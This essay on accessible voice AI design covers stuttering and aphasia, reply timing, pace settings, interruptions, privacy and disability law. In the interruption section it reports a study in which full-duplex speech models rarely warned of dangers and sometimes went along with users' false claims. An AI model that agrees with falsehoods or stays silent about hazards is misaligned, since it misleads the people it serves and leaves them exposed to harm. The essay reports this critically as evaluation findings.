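If a cut-off on a medical line is ten times as bad, the best wait rises to about 1.8 seconds for A and 5.2 seconds for B, and B gets cut off about once every 55 turns instead of once every seven. The tenfold increase in harm less than doubles the wait because so few pauses last that long. Companies that run high-stakes lines can therefore protect callers much better without making the service unusably slow.

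The system needs to wait this long only when the detector is unsure whether the speaker has finished, such as partway through an account number. It can respond sooner after a plain "yes".

STAMMA expects much more patience from human agents. Its guidance for businesses, *Stammering & Customer/ Service User Contact*, includes a script for calls that begin in silence. The agent waits at least 15 seconds, says they are happy to wait, and after another 30 seconds asks the caller to tap the phone twice if they are there. If nothing happens, the agent waits 20 seconds more before politely ending the call, which brings the total wait to over a minute. If the caller taps, the agent repeats the cycle.

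The script is for the start of a call, when many people who stammer find it hardest to speak. Waiting 15 seconds after every sentence would make little sense, but an automated line could easily copy the idea of asking for a tap or a key press before it hangs up on a silent caller.

Long silences can also cause problems for disabled users. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, discusses this in an early draft on voice systems, *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026). If a reply takes too long, people who have trouble planning and organising their actions may not know whether the system heard them, and may speak again. An earlier W3C draft, *Natural Language Interface Accessibility User Requirements* (2022), suggests periodic reminders that the system is waiting. These should be optional, because some people find them distracting or stressful.

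### Let people choose a pace without giving a reason

Users should be able to get more time without telling the company that they stutter, have had a stroke or are still learning the language. In its 2026 draft, W3C recommends letting users set a longer time to answer, and extend or turn off timeouts for everything on their device. It also suggests letting them change settings in ordinary words, such as "Slow down!"

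Someone in the middle of a stuttering block can't ask aloud for more time, so a phone line also needs a key for requesting it. The greeting could include "For more time to speak, press 1", and the key should work throughout the call.

Only 15 percent of STAMMA's respondents had a chance to tell the business about their stammer before their latest call. A pace setting would help the other 85 percent without requiring them to disclose anything. It would also help people who have never been diagnosed, and anyone who needs to find a document or spell a long name.

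STAMMA instead recommends that companies add a note about a communication difference to a customer's record, but only with the customer's consent. The note saves people from asking for time on every call, and human agents can use it as well as machines. But the company then holds information about a disability. Customers should be able to choose the note, the pace setting, or both.

### Don't finish people's sentences unless they want help

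In STAMMA's survey, 32 percent of callers said someone had guessed or assumed their words. STAMMA tells businesses never to finish a caller's sentence, because people who stammer often find it "rude, humiliating and unhelpful". If the person is in a block, a correct guess takes away their chance to say the word. If the guess is wrong, they have to correct the system and still finish the sentence.

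Guidance on aphasia is more open to listeners helping, since the speaker may be unable to find the word. Supported conversation teaches partners to offer prompts, though other advice is closer to STAMMA's and recommends helping only when the person asks. Banning suggestions would leave some people with aphasia stuck, but making them often would annoy many people who stutter.

A system can't reliably tell a block from a word search, so it has to get the preference from the user. It could ask early in the first conversation, "If you get stuck, should I wait or suggest words?" Waiting should be the default, and users should be able to change their answer.

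Developers of other kinds of agents may need the same caution. *FLUID* (2026) describes an agent that guides people through physical tasks and offers "stall help" when it judges that they are still stuck. This makes sense for someone holding the wrong tool, but the same rule applied to speech might make the agent talk over a person who was about to get the word out.

### Stop at once after a false start

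When the user carries on speaking, the system should stop, even in the middle of a word. *FLUID* describes a useful design in which the agent breaks off its sentence and holds any waiting messages until the user has finished. It then drops messages about steps the user has already passed and cancels answers it hasn't started. Otherwise, the user could finish a sentence and then hear several outdated replies in a row.

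How a system responds to interruptions also affects how people talk to it. Rudaz and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent either ignored interruptions, yielded immediately or acknowledged them. The agent's response changed how long people spoke and how easily they interrupted.

The system also needs to keep the words spoken before the false start. STAMMA describes automated lines that respond to any sound a caller makes during a block by playing a message such as "I didn't recognise that, please try again". The caller has to start over, often blocks on the same word, and gets the same message. A short "go on" or silence would be better.

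The system should repeat the request and ask for confirmation before it does anything that can't be undone, as W3C recommends. This catches some cut-offs that neither the caller nor the system detected. A caller who hears "You'd like to cancel your appointment" can still add that they meant only the one on Friday.

### Give people another way through

No wait is long enough for everyone, and some people can't use speech at all on a bad day. STAMMA wants automated lines to offer early access to a trained person and to accept keypad answers. W3C's 2026 draft recommends reserving one digit, usually 0, for reaching a human, and transferring the call directly instead of giving out another number. It also warns that staff too often send people back to the system that just failed them.

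For a job interview, the alternative could be typing the answers or recording them again. For an emergency, the alternative should include text. STAMMA points out that a person loses some independence and privacy if the only alternative is asking a relative to make the call.

The voice system should still be improved even if it offers a keypad or chat window as an alternative, because some people with aphasia can't write, and others can't easily see or handle a keypad.

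### Publish results for the people served worst

Companies should publish cut-off rates for different groups and for the tenth of users who get cut off most. Either figure alone can miss people.

In the earlier example, a system cuts off 3 percent of most people's utterances but 23.8 percent for the 1 percent of users who stutter. The worst-served tenth of users consists of that 1 percent and another 9 percent with the ordinary rate, so its average is only 5.1 percent. A separate figure for people who stutter would reveal the problem. The company should also show the range within each group, because a group average would hide people like the seven in Apple's group of 41 who were cut off in more than half of their utterances.

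The figure for the worst-served tenth includes people who don't belong to any group the company thought to test. Nobody has to reveal or guess at a diagnosis to calculate it.

Measuring the cut-off rate for the worst-served tenth of people requires enough recordings from each person. Suppose a system has the same 3 percent cut-off rate for everyone, and each person records ten utterances. The tenth of people with the most cut-offs would appear to have a rate of about 14 percent by chance alone. To avoid this error, the company can use half of each person's recordings to identify the worst-served tenth and the other half to measure their rate.

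Companies should also publish response delays and the share of requests that people completed. Otherwise, a company could improve its cut-off rate by making everyone wait ten seconds.

### When an agent should interrupt

An interruption is justified when waiting for the user to finish would do more harm than interrupting. The agent should say "Stop" immediately if a user says they are about to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, but it can wait to correct a user who gets the year of a film wrong.

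Correcting most serious mistakes in a phone call can wait too, because the system controls when anything happens. A caller who gives the wrong account number for a transfer loses nothing as long as the system checks it before sending the money. Interrupting makes more sense when the user is doing something while they talk, such as cutting a piece of wood to the wrong length. *FLUID*'s corrections suit this situation because the agent speaks up about consequential mistakes and says what the person is doing and what the step requires.

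Users can also ask for interruptions. One language learner may want the agent to correct each mistake as it happens, while another may prefer to hear the corrections at the end.

Even a useful spoken remark takes time from whoever would have talked next. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes an agent for group conversations, notes that an agent can disrupt the group by speaking or miss a chance to help by staying silent. Researchers have started to measure when agents step in. The benchmark *DIVE* (2026) uses videos of people making mistakes in practical tasks and marks the earliest moment each mistake is visible, as a reference for judging an agent's timing.

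In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (September 2026), Peng, Nuchged and colleagues tested whether full-duplex models interrupt for good reasons. They wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics, each about 50 seconds long, and had synthetic voices read them. Within a topic, they changed only one passage, which could be, for example, a neutral remark, a question to the model, a false claim, or a statement that the speaker was about to do something dangerous. They shortened the gaps between words to at most 0.12 seconds so that the models couldn't just wait for a pause.

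The table shows how often each model began to speak within four seconds of the passage. In the last column, the speaker made a neutral remark and then stayed silent for 1.5 seconds.

| Model | Neutral remark | Direct question | False claim | Danger | Silence of 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 7% | 15% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| PersonaPlex | 10% | 34% | 7% | 16% | 83% |
| PersonaPlex, with extra training | 1% | 21% | 2% | 4% | 56% |
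| VoiceChat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 42% | 35% | 41% | 42% | 68% |

False claims and dangers made almost no difference to whether the models spoke. Raon-SpeechChat talked almost constantly, so it spoke after 42 percent of dangers and 42 percent of neutral remarks. MiniCPM-o spoke after nearly every silence but never after a danger.

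A model that starts talking after 1.5 seconds of silence, but stays quiet when an interruption would protect the user, has close to the worst combination of behaviors for people who pause a lot. In Low's recordings, about a sixth of the pauses by speakers with Broca's aphasia lasted over two seconds, and such a model could start talking during many of them. However, the silences in the test came after complete sentences, where a reply is more reasonable than in the middle of a phrase.

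Asking the models to interrupt didn't help either. In some tests, the speaker began by saying "if I say anything that is wrong, please just interrupt me straight away". Moshi then spoke after 8 percent of false claims and 11 percent of neutral remarks. PersonaPlex spoke after 10 percent of false claims and 9 percent of neutral remarks. A similar request about unsafe actions had almost no effect.

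Peng and colleagues then gave Moshi and PersonaPlex ten seconds of silence to respond. Only 14 to 15 percent of their replies to false claims challenged or corrected them, and 4 to 7 percent of their replies to dangers included a warning or a safer alternative. Timing is therefore not the only problem, since the models usually carried on with the topic and sometimes went along with the false claim even when they had time to speak.

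An AI model judged the replies, and the test didn't include GPT-Live or other large commercial systems, which may do much better. But developers shouldn't assume that a model that can interrupt will do so when it matters. They need to test whether a system gives warnings separately from how it handles pauses, and the promise of quick warnings doesn't justify making it less patient the rest of the time.

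### Would everyone have to wait longer?

If companies raised the default wait before replying, all users would get slower replies, which would be a poor tradeoff for everyday requests. In Apple's test, the setting tuned for mild stuttering prevented about 19 cut-offs per 100 utterances from people with moderate or severe stuttering, but it added 1.22 seconds to each reply.

Suppose 100 people, one of whom stutters, make ten requests each. The longer setting would add about 20 minutes of waiting in total. It would prevent about two cut-offs for the person who stutters and, at best, all of the roughly 30 that the others would have had. That is at least 39 seconds of waiting for each cut-off prevented. If only the person who stutters used the setting, it would add about 6.5 seconds of waiting for each cut-off prevented.

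This is a strong argument for letting people choose the pace on a music app, but it is weak against a longer default pause on a medical or emergency line, where a cut-off can easily delay the caller by more than 39 seconds.

An optional setting for a longer wait only helps people who know it exists, so the system should mention it when it has probably cut someone off, and automatically wait longer for the rest of that call. Preparing the answer during the silence would also shorten the delay for everyone else.

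### People in the same group need different things

A "stuttering mode" with one fixed wait may not suit the same person all the time. Of the 61 people in Lea and colleagues' survey, 40 said their speech changed from day to day and 34 said it changed within a day. The survey found no significant link between how severely people stuttered and how often they used voice assistants, although it was too small to rule one out.

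A mode named for stuttering would be too slow for some people who stutter and too fast for others, and the same person might need different settings in the morning and the evening. The mode would also leave out people who pause in similar ways for other reasons. A few pace settings that users could change during a call would suit more people and wouldn't need a medical name.

### Could a patient system become a health profile?

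A system that learns how long someone pauses is collecting information that could hint at a stroke or dementia. That inference could be wrong, since a second-language speaker or someone reading a number off a card might pause just as long. Even if it's right, someone who called to pay a bill didn't agree to a health assessment.

The company could also use the information against them. STAMMA warns that some fraud checks may treat hesitation as a sign of lying, and says it knows of calls in which banks and customer services mistook stammering for nervousness or dishonesty. If a phone line records pauses to give callers more time, a fraud team with access to those records could use them to flag the same callers.

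The safest design stores only a setting such as "wait four seconds", with no guess about why the person needs it. For a one-off call, the system can delete the setting when the call ends. For a regular user, it can keep the setting on the person's own device or, with permission, in their account, where they can see and reset it. The company should use the setting only for timing.

Even a setting that users choose themselves could become a sign of disability if only disabled people used it, which is another reason to offer it to everyone. To publish results by group, companies should recruit volunteers who agree to describe their speech, rather than try to diagnose people from live calls.

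### What the law requires

Several laws and standards require companies to give disabled people more time or an alternative to speech. None of the texts discussed here mentions end-of-turn detection, and no court appears to have ruled on whether cutting off a caller who stutters violates any of them.

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments and businesses that serve the public. The eCFR's *§ 35.161 Telecommunications* requires governments' automated phone systems to provide "effective real-time communication" with people who use auxiliary aids and services, including text telephones and relay services, in which an operator passes messages between the caller and the other side. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) has the same rule for businesses.

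Regulators had relay and text-telephone users in mind when they wrote the rule about automated systems. The Justice Department's explanation of the rule, reproduced by Corada, discusses access for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, and a letter from the department mentions many complaints that relay users couldn't communicate with automated systems. Most people who stutter speak without an aid or an operator, so a company could argue that the rule doesn't cover them.

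The ADA's general duty of effective communication may be more useful to them. The US Department of Justice's *ADA Requirements* explains that the duty covers people with speech disabilities, and that "simply allowing more time" can be enough for someone who uses a communication board or device. Applying this to a person who blocks would be a small step, but the guidance isn't legally binding and doesn't discuss automated callers or agents.

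Governments must also give "primary consideration" to the kind of help the person asks for, while businesses are only encouraged to consult the person. A caller who asks for more time therefore seems to have a stronger case against a public benefits office than against a bank. Governments and businesses can both refuse a particular kind of help that would be an undue burden, but they must then provide an effective alternative if possible. A large company would find it hard to argue that a longer timer is an undue burden.

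The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), addresses the problem more directly. Since June 2025 it has applied to many consumer products and to services such as banking and online shopping. Products must give users "enough, and flexible amounts of, time for interaction", and those that use speech must offer an alternative to it. Self-service terminals that require a timed response must let people extend the time.

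"Flexible amounts of time" could plausibly include how long a system stays silent before it replies. But the Act's examples of "enough time" are entering a password and reading a website, so it may not have been written with pauses in speech in mind. It is also unclear how the requirement applies to an AI agent on a bank's phone line, because the agent is part of a service. Services have to use accessible products, but a court might have to decide whether the agent counts as a product.

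The Act has exceptions for very small service companies and for disproportionate burdens. According to the European Union's introduction to the text, "lack of priority, time or knowledge" is not a valid excuse.

The Act requires centres that answer Europe's 112 emergency number to reply in the same form when someone contacts them by text, including text that appears as the person types. Countries can delay this requirement until June 2027. It gives people who can't get their words out another way to call for help, but doesn't set how long a voice system should wait for them to speak.

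### What the standards add

Companies can show compliance with the Act by meeting EN 301 549, the European standard for accessible technology. ETSI is one of the bodies that write the standard, and its 2025 draft of the new version has a clause headed "Usage with no or limited vocal capability". The Act has a similar criterion, under which anything that requires vocal input must have at least one mode that doesn't.

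A phone line with a keypad option could satisfy that criterion and still cut people off every time they tried to speak. The criterion guarantees a way around the voice system, which matters most to people who can't speak at all. It helps much less when someone wants to speak but needs four seconds to start a word.

Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) reports that the new version of EN 301 549 came out on September 2, 2026. The 2021 version stays in force until the European Commission officially cites the new one, which is expected on December 16. The main change is a move from version 2.1 to version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's standard for websites.

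Both versions of WCAG require a website that sets a time limit, with some exceptions, to let users turn it off, extend it repeatedly, or adjust it beforehand to at least ten times the default. Applied to a 0.6-second silence timer, the last option would let users raise it to 6 seconds, which is longer than speaker B's best wait even on the medical line.

But whether a silence timer counts as a time limit under WCAG is untested. It limits how long someone can pause, not how long they have to finish a task. A company could also argue that a live conversation needs some limit. WCAG covers web content, so it could apply to a voice assistant on a bank's website but not directly to the same assistant on the bank's phone line.

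W3C's 2022 draft goes further and recommends not limiting response time at all without a compelling reason. If a limit is unavoidable, the system should warn users beforehand and let them adjust it, remove it or extend it before it runs out. This would be a good rule for voice systems, but W3C hasn't endorsed the draft, and nobody is required to follow it.

### Privacy law and inferred conditions

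The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing personal data that reveal someone's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this kind of protection can cover data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. That case was about inferring people's sexual orientation from their partners' names, so it doesn't settle what counts as health information in a voice.

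A label such as "possible aphasia" on a customer's record would almost certainly count as health data. A stored average pause of 2.6 seconds is harder to classify, because many healthy people pause that long at times. Its status could depend on what else the company holds and what it uses the number for. A four-second wait that anyone can choose is much less likely to count, since it doesn't reveal why the person chose it.

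The European Accessibility Act also requires products to protect users' privacy when they use accessibility features, but it doesn't specify what this means for a feature that works by analysing speech.
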